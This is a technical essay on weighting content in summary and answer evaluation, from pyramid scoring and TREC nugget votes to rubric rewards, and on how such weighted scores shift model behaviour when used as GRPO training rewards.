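Van Halteren and Teufel counted the facts in the summaries about Pim Fortuyn using a closely related method, which Passonneau and Nenkova drew on. Van Halteren and Teufel divide text into finer units, which they call factoids. The sentence "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" contains five: there was an arrest, the police made it, and the suspect is white, Dutch and male. If every summary that called the suspect Dutch had also called him male, and vice versa, they would have merged those two factoids. Because the units are finer, each of their summaries had at least twice as many as the summaries about Philippine Airlines, which were about the same length and averaged 15.

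Factoids can also imply one another, so a summary that mentions six shots automatically gets credit for the more general factoid that there were several shots. Pyramid scoring treats every unit as independent unless an annotator notices the connection and counts both.

Van Halteren and Teufel first built a consensus summary from the factoids that at least 30% of the writers had mentioned, then compared other summaries with it, without weighting the factoids. With a cutoff like this, a small difference in the count can decide whether a factoid is included. In the ward example, 40% of the people listed the patient facts. A cutoff of 30% would put all nine facts in the consensus. A cutoff of 50% would leave only the closure and budget facts, and the text about patients would match just one of those five. Teufel and van Halteren's later paper, *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*,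 replaced the cutoff with a sum in which each factoid counts once for every writer who mentioned it. This sum is the same as D in the pyramid formula. They didn't divide it by a maximum because they only wanted to rank summaries against one another.

### Voting on a fixed list

Pyramid scoring requires several people to write full references. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) proposes a version for question answering that takes less work, in which people vote on the importance of facts that someone else has listed.

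They were trying to fix the scoring used at TREC, another series of evaluations that NIST organizes. For each question, one assessor listed relevant facts, called nuggets, from the systems' answers and the assessor's own research. The assessor marked each nugget as "vital", meaning that a good answer has to contain it, or "okay", meaning worthwhile but not essential. Recall, the share of the important content that an answer contains, counted only vital nuggets. For a question about the F16 fighter plane, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974, so any answer without that fact scored zero. In the 2005 test, the median score was zero on 44 of the 75 questions.

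Lin and Demner-Fushman gave the existing lists to nine more people and asked them to mark each nugget as vital or okay. With the original assessor's labels, this made ten votes per nugget. The weight of a nugget is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest number that any nugget on the same list received. The top nugget therefore always has a weight of 1. Recall becomes

R = Σ wₘ / Σ wₙ

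where the upper sum covers the nuggets m that the answer contains, and the lower sum covers all the nuggets n on the list. The table shows the weights for a question about AARP, an American organization for older people.

| Nugget | Original label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest seniors organization | vital | 1.0 |
| Membership eligibility is 50+ | vital | 0.9 |
| 30+ million members | vital | 0.8 |
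| Largest dues-paying organization | vital | 0.7 |
| Volunteers do most of its work | okay | 0.2 |
| Spends heavily on research and education | okay | 0.1 |
| Receives millions for product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
| Receives millions from product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
| Abbreviated its name to attract boomers | okay | 0.0 |

The weights add up to 3.9. An answer that mentions only the volunteers and the spending on research now has a recall of 0.3/3.9, or 0.08, up from zero. An answer with the top two nuggets has 1.9/3.9, or 0.49, almost the same as before. The list also seems to include the same fact about endorsements twice, which voting can't fix.

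Like Max in the modified pyramid score, the lower sum doesn't depend on the answer's length, so a very short answer can't get full marks. To discourage padding, the final score combines recall with a length penalty. An answer may use 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contains, and loses marks if it runs over. TREC adopted this rule because assessors found it impossible to list every fact in an answer. A similar difficulty led the summarization conference to prefer the modified pyramid score.

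### How a vote differs from an inclusion

Voting changes what a weight means. In the ward example, each person could list only five facts, so mentioning the patients meant leaving out something about the budget. Someone voting on the list of nine facts can call all of them vital. The three people who wrote about the budget might well agree that a good answer should mention that the nearest similar ward is 40 km away. That fact would then get five votes, as many as the closure itself, although only two people listed it. The list also reminds voters of points they would have forgotten. Voting therefore removes two of the reasons, lack of space and carelessness, why a sound point can have a low count.

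But a vote also reveals less about priorities, because voters don't have to leave anything out. If all five people call all nine facts vital, the weights are equal and don't show what a short answer should contain. References written under a length limit show what each writer would keep when something has to be cut. Lin and Demner-Fushman's assessors also judged the list quickly and without source documents, to save time.

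Voters can choose only from what is on the list. Lin and Demner-Fushman accept that a fixed list may lack important nuggets, but think the time saved justifies this. The risk is greater for a minority judgment. A writer with an unusual view of what matters can put it into a reference, where it gets a weight of at least 1, but a voter cannot add it to the list. Nenkova and colleagues raise a related concern about TREC's lists. The nuggets came mainly from the answers of computer systems, so a nugget's presence in an answer was no evidence that people considered it important.

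Voters also had no way to object to a nugget. None of them called AARP's shortened name vital, but they could have considered it either a harmless detail or a distraction. A weight of zero is therefore as ambiguous as an omission from a reference.

### Letting language models do the work

Language models now do much of the work in both methods, and the weights often no longer come from human judgments. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated TREC's nugget scoring for systems that look up documents before they answer. GPT-4o read the relevant documents, listed up to 30 nuggets, labelled each as vital or okay, and kept the 20 it ranked highest. It then checked which of them each answer supported. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

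This returns to the system that Lin and Demner-Fushman wanted to replace, with a model in place of the single assessor. It also penalizes uncommon selections more than a pyramid does. If a model labeled only the closure and budget facts vital, the text about patients would score 1/5, or 0.20, instead of 0.76. The all-or-nothing labels are still in use. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a newer version that uses several models but keeps the same main score.

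Pradeep and colleagues compared the automatic scores with scores from NIST assessors, who had edited the model's lists and matched them to the answers by hand. The two methods ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For answers to the same question, the average correlation was only 0.49. A reward has to compare individual answers, and the method is therefore much worse at that than at comparing systems over many questions. Part of the disagreement comes from the way the model writes and labels the list. When the model only had to match answers to the assessors' lists, the correlation for individual questions rose to 0.66. More recent models may do better.

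*SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) keeps the graded weights of the pyramid but replaces the human references with summaries by nine language models. GPT-4o mini extracts the content units from each summary, and a clustering program groups units with similar meanings. A unit's weight is the number of units in its group. Each summary's score is the sum of its units' weights divided by the square root of the summary's length. Wang and colleagues rank the summaries by score and use the ranking to train a smaller model.

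They reason that information is more valuable if more models agree on it. Models are consistent with themselves, but their priorities match those of experts only weakly, so this is a much bolder assumption than the one about equally capable writers. The formula also counts units, whereas a pyramid counts summaries. Suppose five summaries report a ward's closure, and one of them does so twice in different words. If the extracting model lists both versions, the group has six units. The four summaries that mention the closure once get 6 points each for it, and the one that repeats itself gets 12. Dividing by length removes only part of that gain.

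## How many references make the weights stable?

Adding one more person's reference to a pyramid can change its weights and therefore the score of every text. How much the scores change depends on how many references the pyramid already has. Four or five references are usually enough to tell a clearly better summary from a worse one. Precisely ranking several answers to a single prompt takes many more. No number of references guarantees that an uncommon view will get much weight.

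### Testing small pyramids against a large one

Nenkova and colleagues took three sets of about ten news articles each from the 2003 summarization conference, choosing the set with the highest scores there and the two with the lowest. Each set came with four 100-word human summaries, and students with strong verbal skills wrote six more for each. The researchers could then score any one of the ten summaries against a pyramid built from the other nine. They treated that score as correct and checked how often smaller pyramids led to a different verdict.

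They also counted two summaries as equally informative if their scores differed by less than 0.06. They chose this threshold partly because two annotators working independently could give the same summary scores about that far apart. Also, when no number of references clearly separated two summaries, the summaries' scores against nine references differed by less than 0.06.

By this standard, a small pyramid can show a difference between two equally good summaries, miss a real difference, or put the worse summary ahead. The table shows how often each mistake happened. The "false difference" column covers only pairs that were equal with nine references, and the next two columns cover only pairs that differed, so the three don't add up to the total.

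| References | False difference | Missed difference | Reversal | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With one reference, about a third of the verdicts were wrong. With four, reversals had almost disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were missed differences, which Nenkova and colleagues consider the mildest kind. They recommend four or five references as a balance between stability and annotation effort.

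In a second test, they ranked five summaries from each set using pyramids built from the other five. The average correlation with the nine-reference ranking was 0.41 with one reference, 0.65 with two, 0.77 with three and 0.87 with four. All three pyramids with five references reproduced the ranking exactly, but that is only three rankings of five summaries each.

The 0.06 rule matters when the score becomes a reward. Someone evaluating summaries can call two of them equal if their scores are very close, but GRPO has no such rule. Four responses that all score within 0.06 of one another still get full-sized advantages, even if their differences are mostly noise.

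### Why another study asked for 20 or 30

Teufel and van Halteren concluded that stable scores require 20 to 30 references. They used 20 human summaries of one article. For each number of references, they drew two random samples of that size, allowing repeats, and used each sample to rank the same 36 summaries, 16 of them written by machines. With ten references per sample, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.76. The average first passed 0.9 with 19 references per sample.

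Nenkova and colleagues argue that the two results are compatible because the studies set different standards. Suppose six summaries score 0.69, 0.68, 0.67, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64 with one set of references, and another set reverses the scores. The rank correlation is −1, the worst possible. But under the 0.06 rule, all six summaries count as equally good both times, so the reversal doesn't matter.

The studies also differ in what they compared. Nenkova and colleagues compared each small pyramid with a larger one that contained the same references, which makes agreement easier. Teufel and van Halteren compared two samples with each other. If each of two samples produces a ranking that correlates at 0.87 with the true one, and their errors are unrelated, the two rankings will correlate with each other at only about 0.87 × 0.87, or 0.76. This accounts for some of the gap between the studies' results,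 though one needed four references to reach its figure and the other needed ten.

The stricter standard is closer to what a reward needs. Teufel and van Halteren accept that scoring many texts with a few references each may produce a stable ranking of systems. They don't expect it to give reliable feedback on a single text, which matters here because GRPO compares responses to a single prompt. But errors that vary from prompt to prompt will partly cancel over a long training run. Five references per prompt may therefore work with thousands of prompts, although many individual rewards will be wrong.

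### Do two annotators give the same score?

Even when the pyramid is fixed, annotators have to decide which of its units a text expresses. At the 2005 conference, pairs of annotators independently matched the same 27 summaries to the same pyramid, for each of six sets of articles. They had no training and little time, and the pyramids contained between 88 and 171 units. Nenkova and colleagues measured Krippendorff's alphas between 0.49 and 0.68, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

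The two annotators agreed more on scores than on individual matches, since they can find different units that add up to the same weight. Correlations between their modified scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. But for the same summary, their modified scores differed by 0.056 on average, and their original scores by 0.062. These differences are about as large as the smallest one Nenkova and colleagues treat as meaningful. The gap was widest, at about 0.10, for a set where one annotator was short of time and didn't use the script meant to keep the annotations consistent.

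Other annotators have agreed more closely. *Automated Pyramid Summarization Evaluation* (Gao, Sun and Passonneau, 2019) cites a 2010 study in which alpha averaged 0.78 for matching summaries by 16 systems. In the same study, pyramids that different people built from the same references ranked the systems in the same order, although their units didn't match exactly. So how people divide the text into units seems to matter little for comparing systems. It could matter more for a single answer, because there is nothing to average over.

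### Ten people voting on nuggets

Votes on a fixed list take much less work to collect than references, so Lin and Demner-Fushman could test a larger panel. They used their ten sets of "vital" and "okay" labels to rescore every system entered in TREC's question-answering tests in 2003, 2004 and 2005, between 54 and 72 entries a year. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

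The first row of the table shows how well the ranking from the official labels agreed, on average, with the rankings from the nine other people's labels. The second row shows how well the ranking from all ten people's pooled votes agreed with the ranking from each person's labels.

| Source of the ranking | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 0.896 | 0.920 | 0.884 |
| Pooled votes of ten people | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.927 |

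The improvement is statistically significant but small. Some of it is automatic, because each person's own votes make up a tenth of the pool. Going from one person to two brought a significant gain, but adding more people after that did not.

Lin and Demner-Fushman still recommend about five voters, because more votes leave fewer questions with a median score of zero. In the 2005 test, the number of such questions fell from 44 with the official labels to 27 with nine or more voters, and it changed little after the fifth voter. This is also a good reason for a developer to collect more votes, because when most responses to a prompt score zero, there are few score differences to train on.

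In all three years, the pooled ranking agreed least with the same assessor, with correlations of 0.912, 0.899 and 0.881. In 2004, this assessor's ranking was closer to the official one (0.908) than to the pooled one. The reason may be strictness more than unusual taste. In 2004 and 2005, this assessor's labels produced more zero medians than anyone else's, as one would expect from a person who calls few nuggets vital. Even so, an average correlation of 0.93 or 0.94 can hide the fact that the pool represents one person less well every year.

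### Averaging over facts or over people

NIST tried the voting scheme in its 2006 test. Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, compared the results with scores based on a single assessor's labels. Eight assessors provided nine sets of labels for 75 questions, because the person who wrote each list of nuggets labelled it again later. That person's two sets of labels didn't always match. On a question about Prince Edward's wedding, the assessor first marked the couple's long courtship as vital and later as okay.

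The average scores of the 59 entries hardly depended on whether they came from pooled votes or one person's labels (correlation 0.987). The correlation was 0.870 for answers to individual questions. Pooled votes separated the systems better, with significant differences in 617 of 1,711 pairs, compared with 557 for the single assessor. The extra labelling took each assessor a couple of hours.

Dang and Lin object that their own method's pooled weights describe "a mythical average user" who may not resemble anyone, whereas one assessor's labels describe what a real person wanted to know. They therefore tested an alternative that scores an answer separately against each person's labels and then averages the scores. Averaging the scores assumes only that particular people find particular facts important, while pooling the votes assumes that some facts are important in themselves.

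Choosing between averaging recall across people and pooling their votes made almost no difference, and the two methods had a correlation of 0.985 on individual questions. The hospital ward example shows why. Three people listed the closure and four budget facts, and two listed the closure and four patient facts. An answer with the closure and the budget facts covers everything on three people's lists and one fact in five on the other two, so its average recall is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.2)/5 = 0.68. An answer with the closure and the patient facts gets (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.2)/5 = 0.52. Pooling the votes gives the same recall, 17/25 and 13/25.

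The two methods give different recall only if some people mark more facts than others. Averaging the scores gives each fact half of a person's weight if that person marked two facts, and a tenth if they marked ten. The average still favors the majority's facts, even though scoring against each person separately sounds fairer to a minority.

### What stability does not measure

These studies test whether a few people's choices predict the choices of a larger group, usually one that includes them, not whether the weights are right. As the number of references grows, the share that mention a fact approaches the share of all such writers who would mention it. If 40% of these writers would mention the patients when a ward closes, extra references only make the estimate of that 40% more precise. The answer with only patient facts scores 0.76 whether there are five references or 5,000, as long as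 the proportions stay the same.

When Teufel and van Halteren drew samples of 50 references, the rankings were almost perfectly stable, with a correlation of 0.98, but some of the human summaries still scored very low. They explain that these summaries were especially short, took a different angle on the story, or both. They don't say how many were of each kind, but a summary with an unusual angle can stay near the bottom however many people contribute to the weights.

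Rankings of systems are even less informative about uncommon views. Suppose ten systems answer questions about hospital closures and none mentions patients. Their ranking will be the same whatever weight the patient facts have. A high correlation between the rankings produced by two sets of weights therefore shows only that the weights agree about the content on which the systems differ.

### How often five writers miss a view

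A small sample may also miss an uncommon view entirely. Suppose 20% of doctors would include a warning about kidney disease when answering a question about ibuprofen. If a developer picks five doctors at random to write references, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of them includes the warning. There is a 41% chance that exactly one does, a 20% chance that two do, and a 6% chance that three or more do.

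The next table gives the chance that a point is missing from every reference. The last column shows how many references are needed for a 95% chance that at least one includes it.

| Share of writers who would include the point | 1 reference | 5 references | 10 references | 20 references | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 14 |
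| 10% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 59 |

These figures are consistent with the finding that four or five references give fairly stable scores. Most of a text's score comes from units that many people include, and those show up even in a small sample. Rare units hardly affect the total, so the score can stabilize while many of them are still missing. Teufel and van Halteren found that the number of different factoids was still rising at 50 summaries, with no sign of levelling off. About half of the growth came from new information, and the rest from splitting existing factoids more finely.

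The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes the writers are a random sample, but doctors from one hospital may share habits and leave out the same things. It also assumes everyone who thinks the warning is important will write it down, but people don't always make the same choice each time. If the 20% who favor the warning include it only half the time, the chance that it is missing from all five references rises from 0.33 to 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

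It also matters whether the same people write for every prompt. With five new writers each time, a view that 20% of people hold gets no weight on about a third of the prompts, but its average weight over the whole training set is 1 out of 5, matching its support. If the same five people write all the references, there is a one-in-three chance that none of them holds the view, in which case it is missing from the whole training set. Spreading the work over many writers reduces this risk without adding references.

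Voting on a fixed list can do worse than a pyramid here. If one person writes the list from their own idea of what matters, it has an 80% chance of missing a view that 20% of people hold, however many people vote. The risk was probably lower at TREC, because the assessors also drew on many systems' answers.

### Automating the units and the matching

Collecting 14 references for every prompt would be expensive, and so would the annotation. According to Pradeep and colleagues, NIST assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write a list of nuggets from scratch, and about an hour to correct a list from a language model.

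PyrEval, a program by Gao and colleagues, automates the annotation but still counts human references. It cuts the references into clauses, represents each clause's meaning as a list of numbers, and groups similar clauses from different references. A group's weight is the number of references in it. PyrEval's scores correlated at 0.85 with manual pyramid scores on 20 student summaries of one topic, but only at 0.50 on summaries by 54 systems.

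A simpler alternative is to use whole sentences from the references instead of content units. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three collections of summaries. A model estimated whether each summary expressed each unit, and the researchers compared the resulting scores with human pyramid scores. The table shows the correlations for different summaries of the same source.

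| Average length of a reference | Units written by people | Units written by GPT-4 | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 words | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 64 words | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 97 words | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Whole sentences were nearly as good as human units for ranking systems, with correlations of at least 0.93, but much worse for judging individual short summaries. GPT-4's units fell between the two for short summaries. Members of the research team who read the units rated GPT-4's about as highly as the human ones, so units can seem good to a reader and still give worse scores. The study provides little evidence about consensus weighting because two of the three collections had only one reference per source.

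AutoNuggetizer, built by Pradeep and colleagues, replaces the human references as well as the annotators. Its rank correlation with NIST assessors was 0.89 when the assessors edited a model's lists, but only 0.73 when they wrote lists from scratch. Part of the drop comes from sample size, since only 20 questions had lists written from scratch, and the correlation on 20 of the questions with edited lists was 0.83. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from anchoring, where people who start from a model's list tend to stay close to it. If so, checking a model's list by hand won't reliably restore points that the model left out.

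The model was also stricter than the assessors when it matched nuggets to answers. On the edited lists, it labeled 19% of the nuggets "partial support", which earns nothing in the main score, while the assessors gave that label to 7%.

Recent TREC evaluations still use people for some steps. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* describes an evaluation in which four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, produce the nuggets, and NIST assessors edit them in one version. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a report-writing test that uses human-curated nuggets throughout. Assessors match them to short reports by hand, and a Llama model matches them to long ones.

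Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *DoGMaTiQ* whether counting can pick out the important content. Their program has a language model summarize each source document and write questions and answers about it, then merges questions that ask the same thing. They compared three ways to choose 20 questions per topic. The first took the questions that came up most often across the documents, the second used a classifier with 19 criteria, such as clarity and how well a question fits the reader's goal, and the third chose at random.

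They then ranked 59 report-writing systems with each set of questions and compared each ranking with one based on human-written nuggets. The classifier reached a tau of 0.73, random choice 0.59 and counting 0.54. Li and colleagues warn that counting can miss facts that are essential to a good answer but appear in only a few documents. The classifier had an advantage because it had learned from examples of human-written nuggets. When a Llama model wrote the questions, all three methods did much worse, and random choice did slightly better than the other two.

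A pyramid counts how many people chose to include a fact, whereas this method counts source documents, which may repeat a fact simply because it is standard background. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that a developer can save money by counting how often a fact appears in whatever texts are available, but it is not direct evidence against counting human references.

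## What happens when the weighted score is used to train a model?

A pyramid gives slightly less credit for content that fewer people chose. Because GRPO rescales the scores in each group of responses, training can amplify that difference until the model regularly leaves the content out.

### Two formulas with the same numerator

To train on a pyramid, a developer would collect several references for each prompt, build the pyramid once, and have a judge model check every response against it. The reward for a response y would be

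R(y) = Σ wᵢcᵢ(y) / Max

Here wᵢ is the number of references that express unit i, and cᵢ(y) is 1 if the judge finds the unit in the response and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted rubric reward, as Gunjal and colleagues define it, is

r(y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(y) / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ(y) is 1 if the response meets that criterion.

| Part of the formula | Pyramid reward | Rubric reward |
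|---|---|---|
| What the judge looks for | A fact or point from the references | Any property of a response, including tone and safety |
| Source of the weight | The number of references with that point | A person's or a model's opinion of its importance |
| Penalties for bad content | None in the standard version | Possible, through negative weights |
| Denominator | The highest total for a text of a given size | The total weight of all the criteria |

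With the same units, weights and judge, the modified pyramid score and the rubric reward would train a model in the same way under GRPO, because they differ only in their denominators. In the hospital ward example, the weights of the nine facts add up to 25 (5 for the closure, 3 for each budget fact and 2 for each patient fact). A response with the closure and the budget facts gets a modified pyramid score of 17/17 and a rubric reward of 17/25. A response with the closure and the patient facts gets 13/17 and 13/25. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so dividing every reward by 25 instead of 17 doesn't change the advantages.

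The original pyramid score would train a model differently, because its denominator depends on the response. A response that reports only the closure gets full marks. The best response with five facts gives the judge more chances to miss something, so its average reward would be slightly lower, and a model trained on this score could learn to stop after one sentence.

### The nearest experiments

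Studies that train a model directly on a pyramid of human references are hard to find. In *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, Arumae and Liu (2018) came fairly close. They turned human abstracts into fill-in-the-blank questions and rewarded a summarizer for selecting content that helped answer them. This resembles a reward for content units, but it didn't depend on how many people mentioned a fact.

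The ranking method of Wang and colleagues weights content by how often it recurs, but across summaries written by nine language models. They ranked the models' summaries of 1,000 news articles and trained a small model to give the higher-ranked ones a higher probability. They then compared its output with human-written references for 54 other articles. On ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, the model scored 44.8, against 43.8 for a model trained without ranking. On BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, it scored 51.7, lower than the 53.3 of the model trained without ranking.

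We can learn little from these results about consensus weighting among people. The gain on ROUGE-1 is about as large as the variation between training runs. For any test article with several references, Wang and colleagues kept only the score for the best match, so the test couldn't show whether the model had moved toward content that most people chose. Rubric rewards are the best evidence available, because they share the pyramid's formula and researchers have trained many models on them, but their weights don't come from consensus among people.

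### Who decides how much a criterion is worth?

In the study by Gunjal and colleagues, a language model derived each rubric from one reference answer. It labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. Avoiding a pitfall earned 0.9, and meeting an essential criterion earned 1.0.

One of their examples shows how a single writer's judgment can end up in the weights. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference recommends starting cautiously with about 150. The rubric lists a clear recommendation of about 150 as an essential criterion. A response that argues well for a different cautious dose loses that credit, and the rubric doesn't show whether other physicians would have chosen 150.

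Sometimes the reference contributes very little to the rubric. For one chemistry question, the reference is a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, so most of them must have come from the question or from the model's standard for a good answer.

Gunjal and colleagues used these rubrics to train a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt. Compared with training on a judge's rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric, the rubrics raised the score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (both are relative gains). In the best version, the judge saw all the criteria with their labels and gave one overall rating, which left the weighting to the judge instead of using the weighted sum.

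The labels themselves added nothing measurable. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. So having a broad set of criteria helped, but ranking them did not. In the ward example, equal weights would remove the penalty on the patient facts, because the budget response and the patient response would each meet five of the nine criteria. But a model assigned these labels after reading one reference, and counts from several people might carry more information.

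There is also evidence in favor of unequal weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where equal weights favor a wrong answer about the capital of France over the right one, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. The paper's method asks a model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair of criteria and in both orders, then finds the weights that best fit all the answers. The weights therefore describe one model's priorities. If one criterion beats two others that tie, and each win counts as a ratio of 2 to 1, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Yang and colleagues report that these weights picked the better of two responses more accurately than equal weights on six benchmarks, and also produced better models when used for training.

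### Physicians' points in HealthBench

People set HealthBench's weights. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A response's score is the sum of the points it earns, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available.

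Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public reimplementation of the test, works through the case of a woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | +5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 |
| Recommends asking a healthcare provider about the dose | +4 |
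| Makes up clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 |

A response that meets the four positive criteria and avoids the two negative ones scores 22/22. A response that ignores only the fear of needles scores 16/22, or 0.73. If a response meets all four positive criteria but makes up clinical information, it scores 14/22, or 0.64.

Unlike a pyramid, a point system lets a physician give an unusual concern 7 points because it seems vital, or object to content by giving it negative points. But the points don't show how many other physicians would agree.

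According to Inspect Evals, a second version of the test covers 3,671 conversations and keeps only criteria for 34 behaviors on which physicians strongly agreed. Van Halteren and Teufel's consensus summary uses a similar cutoff, dropping any fact without enough support. This makes sense for comparing models because the results are less noisy. Used as a reward, though, the score would give a model no credit for a sound point that most physicians wouldn't have asked for.

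Training on physicians' rubrics doesn't clearly produce better models than training on rubrics a model derives from reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues tried both, and the trained models scored 34.8% and 35.9% respectively on HealthBench. The difference is small and comes from a single comparison, but the result gives developers a financial reason to let a model write the rubrics.

### Five roles played by one model

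Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, try to get several points of view without asking several people. They have a language model write criteria in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model typically writes three to seven criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. The method then pools the criteria and deletes one only if its text exactly matches an earlier one.

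Criteria that require the same thing in different words therefore all stay in the rubric. Fu and colleagues do this on purpose, since they regard agreement between roles as a sign of importance. This has the same effect as consensus weighting. If three roles each ask for the budget in different words, at 3 points each, the budget is worth 9 points, while a concern that only one role raises is worth at most 3. But if the three roles happen to use identical words, the method deletes two of the copies and the budget is worth 3, so the weight depends on phrasing that has nothing to do with importance.

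One of their published rubrics shows the effect. The prompt asks for an analysis of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. One criterion rewards a response for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical, and another rewards it for acknowledging that the request is too broad or infeasible. Each is worth 3 points, so this concern accounts for 6 of the 25 points, or 24%. If it were counted once, it would account for 3 of 22, or 14%. The extra weight does no harm here because the concern is a good one, but Yang and colleagues describe a case in which three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation, so a less informative response beats one that explains both sides of a question.

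When Fu and colleagues had a model merge overlapping criteria, accuracy at picking the correct one of two responses on JudgeBench fell from 56.9% to 43.7%, with a seven-billion-parameter model as the judge. Repetition may carry useful information about importance. However, the merging step also removed criteria that conflicted with one another, which could explain the drop instead.

As a reward, the pooled rubric did better than a rubric from one generic evaluator. A three-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 prompts scored 63.7 on BiGGen Bench, a general test of open-ended tasks, compared with 62.0 for the best alternative. On a difficult subset of HealthBench, it scored 32.1 compared with 28.7. The second gain is uneven:

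| Part of the HealthBench score | One generic evaluator | Five roles |
|---|---|---|
| Communication quality | 43.0 | 55.1 |
| Instruction following | 35.5 | 42.0 |
| Context awareness | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| Completeness | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Accuracy | 25.8 | 24.3 |

The model improved mostly in how it communicates and follows instructions, while its accuracy and completeness fell slightly. One possible reason is that the user, the educator and the linguist all care about clear writing, so the pool contains repeated demands for clarity. If so, the choice of roles also determines which concerns get extra weight.

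The roles add something beyond a longer list. With a small judge, the five roles reached 51.2% accuracy on a benchmark of response comparisons, compared with 43.9% from running the generic evaluator five times. But one model, rather than five people, plays the roles, so agreement between them may reflect only what that model tends to say.

### How training magnifies a small penalty

Suppose a model has learned to give five facts in each answer about the ward. Half of its responses contain the closure and the four budget facts, and score 17/17. The other half replace one budget fact with the distance to the nearest similar ward, and score 16/17. The mean is 16.5/17 and the standard deviation is 0.5/17, so the advantages are

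(17 − 16.5) / 0.5 = +1 and (16 − 16.5) / 0.5 = −1

If the responses in the second half contained only the closure and patient facts, they would score 13/17, and the advantages would again be +1 and −1. When a group has only two different scores, the size of the gap between them cancels out. The response that mentions the distance gets 94% of the best possible pyramid score, but training discourages it as strongly as a response that is missing every budget fact.

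Training pushes even harder against each such response when they are rare. If one of a prompt's 16 responses scores 16/17 and the other fifteen score 17/17, the lower-scoring response gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26 each. Once the model stops producing such responses, every score is the same, so the reward would not bring the patient facts back.

The full effect appears only when the responses are otherwise the same. Early in training, other differences are usually larger. Suppose half of the responses also omit the closure, independently of whether they mention the distance, and that this lowers their score by 5 points. The table compares this early stage with a later one, when the model always reports the closure.

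| Response | Total weight | Advantage early on | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure and four budget facts | 17 | +1.18 | +1 |
| Closure, three budget facts and the distance | 16 | +0.78 | −1 |
| Four budget facts, no closure | 12 | −0.78 | – |
| Three budget facts and the distance, no closure | 11 | −1.18 | – |

At first, training encourages the response that includes the closure and the distance, because it scores higher than most of the group. Later, training discourages the same response, even though its score has not changed. A developer who checks for lost content only at the start of training could therefore miss the problem.

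Much of this depends on dividing by the standard deviation. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm without that division, in which a response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean. The advantages in the first example would then be about +0.03 and −0.03, and prompts with larger reward differences would have more influence on the model. Training would still push the model in the same direction, because the response with the highest reward still has only budget facts. A long enough run would move the model toward that response unless something else prevented it, such as GRPO's limit on how far the model can drift.

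### Free length and the price of a fact

The example assumes that every answer has room for exactly five facts. If length is neither limited nor penalized, the best response under a rubric reward or a modified pyramid score contains all nine. The patient facts then add 2 points each without displacing other facts. This protects less popular content, but it also encourages padding, since a response can add anything without losing credit for what it already contains.

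In practice, models' responses do get longer. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics, using a different judge model for each training run. The table shows the scores and average response length from each run on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Judge used in training | HealthBench score | Average length in characters |
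|---|---|---|
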